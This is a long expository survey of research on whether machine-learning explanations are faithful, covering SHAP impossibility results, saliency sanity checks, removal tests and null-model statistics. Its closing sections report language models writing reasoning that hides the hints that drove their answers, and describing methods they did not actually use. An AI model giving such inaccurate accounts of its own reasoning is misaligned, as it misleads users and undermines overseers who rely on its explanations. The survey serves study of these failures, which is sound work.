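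Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations of the same kind remains uninformative for the classes in the middle column, provided the anchors don't overlap. This matters because analysts often average the SHAP values of many cases to get a picture of the whole model.

The anchor theorem also shows how strict the definition is. If 100 random cases meet an anchor's condition and only 40 get the predicted output, few people would still believe that the anchor's precision is 95%. Under the definition, however, the result doesn't rule out that precision, because a tree with 95% precision could have produced it. Günther and colleagues leave exclusion with high probability to future research. So far, the theorems show that some conclusions don't follow with certainty, which is weaker than showing that the explanations provide no evidence.

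### Attributions and guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who looks only at an attribution and chooses between two answers to a question about the model, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. Specificity is the lowest probability that the user chooses the first answer, across all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the equivalent probability for the second answer. Choosing by coin toss gives 0.5 for both.

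Their theorem covers any attribution method that is *complete*, meaning that the attributions sum to the output minus an average or baseline output, and *linear*, meaning that in a purely additive model each input's attribution depends only on its own part of the sum. SHAP is both. So is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline case, such as an all-black image, to the case in question. For every such method,

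specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which is no better than the coin. The model class must only be rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are.

This is because these attributions also depend on how the model behaves far from the case. Whatever the model does near the applicant, changing it elsewhere can give the attribution any chosen value. With the lender's two models, for example, a user who infers from −3/8 that sufficient income would secure the loan is right about f and wrong about g, and any other reading of the number would also be wrong about at least one of them. By contrast, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which ignores distant behaviour, reliably shows whether a small enough change in an input affects the output.

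For someone who can run the model, it is simpler to change the input and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the output can change only at a known, limited rate. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false positives. A developer with a fast model can easily do that many.

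### What an importance of zero claims

People often read an attribution of zero as proof that an input doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. If that reading is wrong, a trial could drop a rule that does affect the result.

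*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several claims that an importance score of zero might express: that the model ignores the input, that the input is unrelated to the outcome in the data, that it adds nothing once the other inputs are known, that removing it would not make the best achievable predictions worse, or that changing it in the real world would not change the outcome. Even in simple models, one of these claims can be true while another is false. If a lender's data contain the same income figure twice and the model averages the two columns, either column could be removed without loss of accuracy, even though the model uses both. A bank that reports "zero importance" for gender therefore needs to state which claim it is making, and the paper shows that common definitions of fairness correspond to different claims.

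For SHAP and integrated gradients, the guarantee runs in one direction. An input that the model ignores gets zero, but an input can also get zero because its effects cancel. Suppose the lender had a third model with these scores:

| | Arrears | No arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient income | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sufficient income | 0.9 | 0 |

An applicant with insufficient income and no arrears scores 0.6 and gets the loan. With arrears the score would be 0.3 and the lender would refuse, so the payment record decides the case. Yet the payment record's SHAP value is zero. Adding the record before income moves the average score from 0.45 to 0.30, and adding it after income moves the average from 0.45 to 0.60. The SHAP value is the mean of these two changes, −0.15 and +0.15.

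This model is contrived, and Raskutti and colleagues do not claim that such cancellation is common in practice. Saliency maps also have a more ordinary problem. Raskutti and colleagues explained a network's outputs for ten images of the digit 0, the five it classified most confidently and the five it classified least confidently. The maps for the confident ones were almost blank. The network's confidence was so high that a slight change to any pixel made practically no difference, so the gradients had vanished. Read literally, the maps would mean that no pixel mattered to the network's most confident outputs. Integrated gradients avoided this problem because it also measures the slope at points between the baseline and the image.

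### When methods disagree

Many practitioners run several explanation methods on the same output and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often met disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different kinds of model. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study of 24 data scientists, participants either chose between explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

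Two methods can explain the same decision differently without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that median rank correlations between supposedly interchangeable methods fall below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of inputs and 0 no relation. It argues that in most reported disagreements the methods measure different quantities, as SHAP and the gradient did for the lender's arrears, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. The paper recommends checking first that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing inputs the same way, and then that neither has a large sampling error. A disagreement counts against a method only if it remains after these checks. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly attributes disagreement to differences in how methods fill in omitted inputs and handle interactions between inputs, and it looks for regions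 of the data where the explanations agree.

This means the methods are less at fault, but the data scientists still have the same problem. If two correct explanations rank different inputs as most important, a provider can choose whichever looks better.

Different models can also produce the same output with different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 20 data sets between models that agreed on a prediction. In 76.8% of them, at least one of the top three inputs by SHAP differed between the models, and in 8.0% all three did. On census data, sex could appear among the top three for a logistic regression but not for an ensemble of trees that made the same prediction, so a fairness audit would raise a concern about only the logistic regression. Both explanations may be faithful, since the models are different. The results count slightly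 in SHAP's favour, because differing SHAP values help to distinguish models that give the same output. But the values don't determine how either model would treat an applicant whose details changed.

### Are real models this unruly?

One objection is that nobody deploys a tree of unlimited depth, or a function whose output changes sharply near one applicant and nowhere else. Training tends to produce more regular models, and the theorems show that explanations become informative once the model's complexity is limited.

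F describes what the recipient knows, so if a bank's model is a tree of depth four, an applicant who hasn't been told this can't use the fact. A limit on depth may also achieve little, because the proof for shallow trees works by using up all the leaves. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million, so it needs a sample of about that size before SHAP values exclude anything. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they establish whether an explanation carries information but not how much.

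Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the objection on ordinary networks trained on five tabular and three image data sets. They trained ten networks per data set and asked, for 20 cases each, whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were still close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on the tabular data, probably because the networks had learned fairly simple functions, but on images every method was near chance. The objection therefore holds to some extent for simple models and local methods. However, the networks were small, the data sets were standard research ones, and a user could not have known in advance which method would work.

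In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Any explanation with a significantly shorter program must differ from the model on some inputs. For models whose outputs change at a limited rate, the program length needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so this limit alone doesn't make a model with hundreds of variables easy to explain. But an explanation of a single case can be much simpler and still be accurate for similar inputs.

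### Publishing facts about stability

Günther and colleagues propose publishing more information with each explanation instead of restricting the model. For gradients, they suggest adding two numbers, a radius r and a rate δ. Between any two points within distance r of the case, the gradient may change by at most δ times the distance between them. They prove that this guarantee makes the gradient informative for the class of functions with bounded gradients, where the gradient alone was not.

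Suppose a lender approves scores above 0.5, and an applicant has a score of 0.40 with a gradient for income of 0.05 per £1,000. The gradient alone does not guarantee anything about the score after a £5,000 raise. Now suppose the lender adds that, within £10,000 of the applicant's income and with everything else unchanged, the gradient changes by at most 0.004 per £1,000. A £5,000 raise then adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the score, with an error of at most ½ × 0.004 × 5² = 0.05. The new score must lie between 0.60 and 0.70, so the applicant would get the loan. The explanation is also now easy to refute, because a single run of the model with the higher income would show it to be false if the score fell outside that range.

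The remedy works only if the model is stable. An honest lender with an erratic model might have to report a radius of £10, which would at least warn the applicant not to rely on the explanation. Decision trees need different facts, such as their maximum depth or the distance over which the decision stays the same, because their gradients are zero between jumps. The numbers also have to be true, and an outside auditor might need to test a very large number of cases to confirm a stability guarantee, because it covers infinitely many possible inputs.

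Günther and colleagues think uninformative explanations can still be useful. A developer looking for bugs can treat one as a hint and test it by running the model. They worry more about high-stakes uses, where a patient or loan applicant may act on the explanation, or try to base a legal challenge on it, without being able to run the model.

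## Testing an explanation against the model it describes

A developer can test a counterfactual explanation with a single run of the model. Feature attributions are harder to test, because "this pixel matters most" does not by itself predict any particular output. Researchers still disagree about what should happen if such a statement is true.

Many practitioners have no settled way to check an explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and 23.5% had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it.

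### Randomising the model

Replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers gives a null model, one known to lack the mechanism in question. If a saliency method describes what the trained network learned, its maps should change substantially when the parameters are randomised. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this prediction to test saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. A method that gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot be explaining how images relate to their correct labels.

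In their main experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image network layer by layer, starting from the output end. Maps of the plain gradient changed, but those from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values and produces sharper pictures, hardly did. The Guided Backprop maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues later issued a correction saying that randomising the lowest layers does distort Guided Backprop's maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone who only looked at the picture could easily have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original.

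*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that useless maps can pass this test. A method that outputs fresh random noise gets an excellent score because two noise maps have nothing in common. Faithful maps can also do badly. If only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers work as before and may still ignore, for example, the surface of a lake behind a fish. The lake then cannot affect the output of either network, so a faithful map should leave it blank both times. The test penalises this similarity. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient on this second test, the reverse of their ranking under randomisation.

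The result also depends on the task. In a picture of a single digit on a blank background, even a random network's map may highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and based the label on the espresso alone. Guided Backprop passed the test on this task, since its map of the trained network concentrated on the espresso, while its map of a random network covered both halves. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

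Even the choice of similarity measure can decide the outcome. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, where 1 means the same pattern. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they show.

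Because of such problems, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation only as a complementary check, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a useful companion test in which the tester shifts the inputs and adjusts the model so that its behaviour stays the same. Any change in the explanation then counts against the method. Both tests assess a method in general, so a pass gives little reason to believe any particular map.

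### Removing the important inputs

If an attribution ranks the inputs correctly for a particular case, removing the highest-ranked ones should lower the output faster than removing others. In a deletion test, the tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels step by step and records the output. In an insertion test, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, which should make the output rise quickly.

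A tester cannot remove an input such as a pixel without putting another value in its place, and the choice of value can change which input an explanation should rank first. Suppose a lender's score is twice the applicant's years in a job plus the years at an address, and an applicant has 3 and 4. Replacing each number with zero lowers the score by 6 for the job and by 4 for the address, so the job should rank first. If the average applicant has 2 years in a job and 1 at an address, replacing each number with the average lowers the score by 2 for the job and by 3 for the address. The address should then rank first, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

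In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in practice when they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement value. They also prove that, for linear models, integrated gradients is among the best methods when zeros replace the inputs, but the plain gradient is among the best when the tester adds random noise instead. A provider could therefore choose the replacement that favours its own method. Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike natural photographs, where it is unclear what the network's output means.

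Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced retraining in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* because removing pixels makes images look unnatural. When they replaced 90% of pixels at random, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar look, not from lost information. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), involves removing the highest-ranked pixels from every image, training a new network, and measuring how far its accuracy falls. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

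Testing an explanation by retraining the model can mislead, because the explanation describes the original model and not the retrained one. If a lender's data contain income in two identical columns and the model uses only the first, a faithful explanation ranks that column as most important. When the test removes that column and retrains the model, the new model can use the second column and lose no accuracy, so the explanation appears to have failed.

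Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the shape of the removed area also matters. They removed pixels from photographs of birds in two ways, neither of which used information about the model.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
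| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a removed rectangle may cover the whole bird. This suggests that making the removed areas more compact is an easy way to improve a score. Song and colleagues did this by blurring existing attribution maps, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, so a better score does not necessarily mean a more faithful explanation.

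Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found another reason ROAR can underrate explanations. Suppose a mane counts strongly towards "horse" and slightly against "zebra". Removing the highest-ranked pixels deletes manes from pictures of horses but leaves them in pictures of zebras. The retrained network can then recognise zebras by their manes, and its accuracy stays high. Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. In the fastest version, the tester retrains only the network's final layer on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual training time, which makes the test about 100 times faster.

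Cai and colleagues found that all three methods in their smaller experiments did worse than random under ROAR with 90% of pixels removed. When they kept the highest-ranked pixels instead, integrated gradients came first every time. But on SwinT, a larger network of a newer type, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking, so a good result on one network evidently does not carry over to another.

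An attribution method can also be trained to optimise removal scores. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to produce attributions with the best possible insertion and deletion scores. As expected, the resulting method beat its competitors on average. It also passed the randomisation test and did well on other measures, which is better evidence of faithfulness because it was not trained to optimise those results.

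### Planting the answer

Testers can avoid some of these arguments by building data in which they know which inputs matter. Hooker and colleagues made a small data set with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model to it. They then removed inputs in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative inputs last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy fell only once they started removing the four informative inputs.

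Hooker and colleagues take this as support for retraining, but the quick fall without retraining can also be read as partly reflecting the original model's real dependence on the twelve uninformative inputs. All 16 inputs contained the same noise, so the model could use those twelve to cancel the noise in the other four.

A planted-answer test has to state whether the planted answer concerns the data or the model. Suppose recorded income is regular pay plus a one-off bonus, and only regular pay predicts repayment of a loan. A sensible model subtracts the bonus from recorded income, so changing the bonus changes the score even though the bonus on its own does not predict repayment. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues have built planted-answer tests around suppressors, and they count it as an error when a method marks one as important.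 That is reasonable if readers will take the explanation as evidence about borrowers, but an attribution to the bonus is correct as a description of the model.

The tester also has to know that the model learned the planted rule. Yona and Greenfeld designed their tasks so that a network could be highly accurate only by using the right object. Their networks for simple shapes and digits reached 99% accuracy, so it is fairly safe to assume they learned the planted rule. The network for pairs of photographs reached only about 77%, so it may have used something else in some images.

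In *AllotNet* (2026), the researchers set every threshold for passing before training. They tested an interpretable model of moral choices about humanitarian aid on an artificial population whose preferences they had planted. One check required the recovered order of seven criteria to have a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the planted order, and the top three criteria to be identical. The test covers weights that can be read directly from a model, but the same design would also suit post hoc explanations. A weakness of this and all other planted-answer tests is that a method that recovers a simple rule from artificial data may still fail on a large model trained on real data.

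### Asking people to predict the model

An accurate explanation of a model should usually help people predict what the model will do next. To test this, researchers show some participants explanations of a model's past outputs and show others only the outputs. Everyone then predicts the model's outputs for new cases. Researchers must hide the explanations for these cases, since they might give away the outputs. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong, because participants could otherwise do well by working out the right answers themselves.

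Suppose one group of participants predicts 60% of a model's outputs correctly without explanations, a second predicts 75% with them, and a third predicts 72% with explanations produced from a randomised network. Most of the 15-point gain must have come from something other than what the explanations revealed about the trained model. Perhaps the extra material made participants concentrate harder.

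In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's behavior. They found clear benefits in very few cases, including LIME on tabular data. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

Such studies remain uncommon in machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% reported some evaluation of faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study of any kind. User studies are slow and expensive, and their results can be hard to interpret. Participants may predict the model's behavior incorrectly because a faithful explanation is too complicated, or correctly despite a false explanation because the model usually does what people expect. The new cases should therefore include some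 where a plausible but false explanation would lead participants to the wrong prediction.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. Of the 8,064 small volumes in the scan, 16 showed a significant difference, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

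The threshold was a probability of one in a thousand, so testing 8,064 volumes should produce about eight false positives. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no active volumes remained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a neural network. The researchers took BERT, a language model used to analyse text, and gave it random parameters, so it had learned nothing about films or language. They passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found many nominally significant correlations between its internal values and whether a review was positive. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal values, and it identified positive reviews better than chance.

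Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the individual correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is a more serious problem because even a random network gives different words different internal values, so a probe can learn to pick out "wonderful" and "terrible" when the network itself has learned nothing. Random guessing is therefore too easy a standard to beat. A better test compares the probe's performance on the trained network with its performance on random ones.

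### Comparing a result with null models

The paper turns this question into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the real model and to B null models, and gives each result a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B).

Suppose there are 99 null models and 4 of them score at least as high as the real one. Then

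p = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 5/100 = 0.05.

Each extra 1 counts the real model as a member of the group. If training made no difference to the score, the real model would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and would have a 5% chance of finishing in the top five. The p-value is not the probability that the explanation is false. Twenty null models can be enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, because the lowest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. However, a researcher who runs this test on 20 layers of a network should expect about one false success, and will repeat the salmon study's error unless they correct for the number of tests.

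The researchers tried the test on three published kinds of finding, each time with 100 null models.

| What the probe read from the network | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer did much better | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Probes did better | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
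| Where a place is on the map (Pythia-160m, a small language model) | Probes did far better | The final layers were clearly better |

The third experiment randomised the layers that process the text but kept the values that the trained model first assigns to each word. Those values alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Comparing the trained model with this null model shows what the later layers add, whereas comparing it with a fully random network would have attributed to those layers information already present in the initial word values. The choice of null model determines what the comparison tests, and the one that is easiest to beat may give the most favourable result.

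A low p-value shows that the score depends on what the network learned, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the information the probe reads. The paper treats reading unused information as one of four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The top-ranked input changes with the random starting point | More samples, margins of error, correction for multiple comparisons |
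| Misspecification | No linear formula can reproduce the lender's product of two inputs | Reporting the remaining error, or using another form of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible explanations fit equally well | A test on which they differ, or a limit on the explanations allowed |
| A measure that doesn't match the claim | A probe can read sentiment, so researchers conclude that the network uses it | Suitable null models, or a more modest claim |

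### Testing the tests

Cai and colleagues describe the paradox that people want explanations because they lack precise knowledge of how a model behaves, but need that knowledge to judge the explanations. The paradox also affects their own tests, which they regard as sound partly because integrated gradients, the method they expected to perform best on theoretical grounds, usually did. This agreement is weak evidence for the tests if theory can't tell us which method is best, and if it can, the tests add little.

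*F-Fidelity* (2024) uses a less circular check. It corrupts an explanation method with increasing amounts of random noise, so the correct ranking is known in advance, with the original first and the most corrupted version last. It then checks which removal tests recover this ranking. The paper's own test, designed to cope with unnatural inputs, did so more reliably than existing ones on several types of data. But this shows only that a test can detect random damage to a reasonably faithful method. The test may still rank a systematically wrong map, such as a blurred one, too highly.

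If a network's score for "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when certain pixels turn grey, anyone with access to the network can confirm the drop. The conclusion that the map as a whole is faithful is less certain. A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by claiming only what it measured.

It also helps to combine tests with different weaknesses. Random noise passes the randomisation test but should do no better than chance when the tester removes inputs. An edge detector may do well on some removal tests because edges often mark the main object, but it fails the randomisation test because its maps never change with the model. Passing both tests rules out these two simple failures, but the map could still be wrong in other ways.

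### When incompatible explanations pass

Several explanations can pass every test run so far. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, adapted here to a lender's network. Suppose two internal units, A and B, each record whether an applicant has arrears, and the network refuses the loan if either unit is on. A developer wants to know which part of the network is responsible for refusals.

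A common test of an explanation is to switch off everything outside the part of the model it identifies and check whether the outputs stay the same. Suppose a network that screens applicants has two interchangeable units, A and B, and either one alone produces the right decision for every applicant. The explanations "the network refuses through A" and "the network refuses through B" then both pass the test. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between them, because they are equally simple.

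A developer who believed the first explanation might remove A to stop the network from penalising arrears, and would discover the mistake when the network refused exactly the same people. Researchers have removed components from real language models and observed other components compensating for them.

To tell the explanations apart, the developer uses a different intervention, forcing A on for an applicant without arrears. The network now refuses the loan. If refusals went only through B, forcing A on would have made no difference, so that explanation is false. Forcing B on instead also causes a refusal, which rules out the explanation that refusals go only through A. The remaining explanation is that either unit is enough.

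Some researchers believe that each network implements one algorithm, which a good enough method could discover. The paper argues that even if they are right, they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. In this small network it is easy to see which intervention to try, but in a large one nobody knows in advance. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one arbitrarily. A developer can still use the predictions those explanations share. Before anyone forced a unit on, both explanations correctly implied that applicants with arrears would be refused, and that switching off A and B together would stop the refusals.

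## Explanations that language models give in words

Testers can measure the error in a program's estimate of SHAP values because those values have a mathematical definition, but they have no such definition for checking an explanation written by a language model. People find fluent prose easy to read and believe, and it is often too vague to test. The explanation also usually comes from the system it describes. Developers train that system to write text that resembles human writing and that people rate highly, and it can do both while describing its own workings wrongly.

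A housing office might use a language model to sort applications into urgent and not urgent. When the model marks one as not urgent, the caseworker might read this explanation: "The applicant's tenancy runs until March, so there is no immediate risk of homelessness." The model may have written this sentence while reasoning towards its answer, or afterwards, when someone asked for reasons. Or a separate program may have produced it from the model's internal activity. The right test for the explanation depends on how it was produced.

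| Origin of the text | What it implies | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | The answer depends on the written steps | Change or remove a step and let the model continue |
| Explanation after the answer | The factors it names matter, and the ones it leaves out don't | Change a factor in the input and run the model again |
| Internal activity | The internal state has the effect that the text describes | Alter the state and look at the output |

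If the caseworker's sentence is right, changing the end of the tenancy to next week should make the application urgent. Changing the applicant's surname should make no difference, but this follows only if the explanation is meant to give every important reason, and it is rarely stated whether an explanation is meant to do so.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This often improves their results, especially in mathematics. Readers naturally take the steps as the reasons for the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimated that 21.7% made central claims that depend on the written steps reflecting a model's actual reasoning.

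Experiments in 2023 first cast doubt on whether the reasoning a model writes shows how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing multiple-choice examples, reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed reasoning in support of their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic inserted hints such as "the answer is C" into prompts. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. How often the models mentioned a hint depended on their design, their training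 and the kind of hint.

Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. No short explanation can mention everything that influenced an answer, and they require only that it include every causally important factor. A hint that changes the answer is clearly important, so these models failed by that standard. But the tests don't show how often models leave out important factors when nobody has planted a hint.

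Other tests check whether the answer depends on the steps. A tester can cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer, which shows whether the model needs the remaining steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts an error to see whether the rest of the reasoning follows it. Models sometimes correct their own errors without mentioning it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but then uses the correct value of 13, so it gets the right perimeter even though its written steps lead to a different answer.

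If an answer changes after a tester edits a written reasoning step, the edit may just have disrupted the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers replace the model's internal values for a step with values that represent something else, and count the step as a cause only if the answer changes to the one they predicted. For example, if a subtotal changes from 30 to 40, the total should rise by exactly 10. By this measure, the usual text-editing test overstates how much answers depend on the written steps. The stronger of the two models tested did better, while the weaker model's steps stopped affecting its answers as the tasks got harder.

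Measurements of the newest models come mainly from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to October 2026. In its recent reports, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that the model's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be compared with each other or with the 2025 figures of 25% and 39%.

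Davies and Bearman recommend at least three kinds of test because no single one catches every failure. Giving the model hints can expose reasoning that only justifies an answer it had already reached. Removing or changing steps can show that the text accompanies a computation without describing it. Rewording the steps without changing their meaning shows whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss. If it does, performance should drop. None of the three companies publishes results for all of these tests.

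### Explanations after the answer

When asked how it reached an answer, a language model can describe a textbook method that it didn't use. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with something like a memorised table. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

Checking such an explanation against a model's internals takes a lot of work. A cheaper test is whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models, mostly from 2025, yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person, first without its explanation and then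 with it. Most of these similar people came from the same real data sets and differed from the original in at most two features. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

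Part of a gain like this could come from general knowledge about heart disease rather than knowledge about the model. Mayne and colleagues therefore compared each model's explanations with those that other models wrote after giving the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other models were stronger. This control serves a similar purpose to a null model, and the result suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that wrote them.

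However, 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The figure was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. This principle was precise enough for the researchers to test by swapping the men and women, and in a single run GPT-5.2 contradicted it by choosing to swerve.

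When models predicted income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the second person had a different level of education, and about 1.25 times as common if they had a different occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. These results do not fit the idea that models mainly hide social bias, which the previous example might suggest. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most to the task.

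In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use instead of planting a hint. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts. A second language model picks out a surprising response, proposes a cause and tests that explanation with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although the value called "max" was not the highest number the code could return. After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. An investigation like this costs about $1–2. CHIVE also found unfaithful chains of thought that no hint had provoked.

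Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results as facts, because the written explanations may be partly wrong even when they sound convincing. They also trained models to predict whether an edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. Training them to write better explanations had mixed results.

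### Text from internal activity

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for turning activations into English. It uses two modified copies of the model being explained. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* calls this a round trip.

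Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't train the verbaliser on correct examples. They start by training both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then reward the verbaliser when the reconstructor gets close to the original numbers. The score is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

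so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The initial training gets to about 0.3–0.4 and the full training to 0.6–0.8. This score does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. They stay readable because of the initial summaries and a penalty for moving too far from that style.

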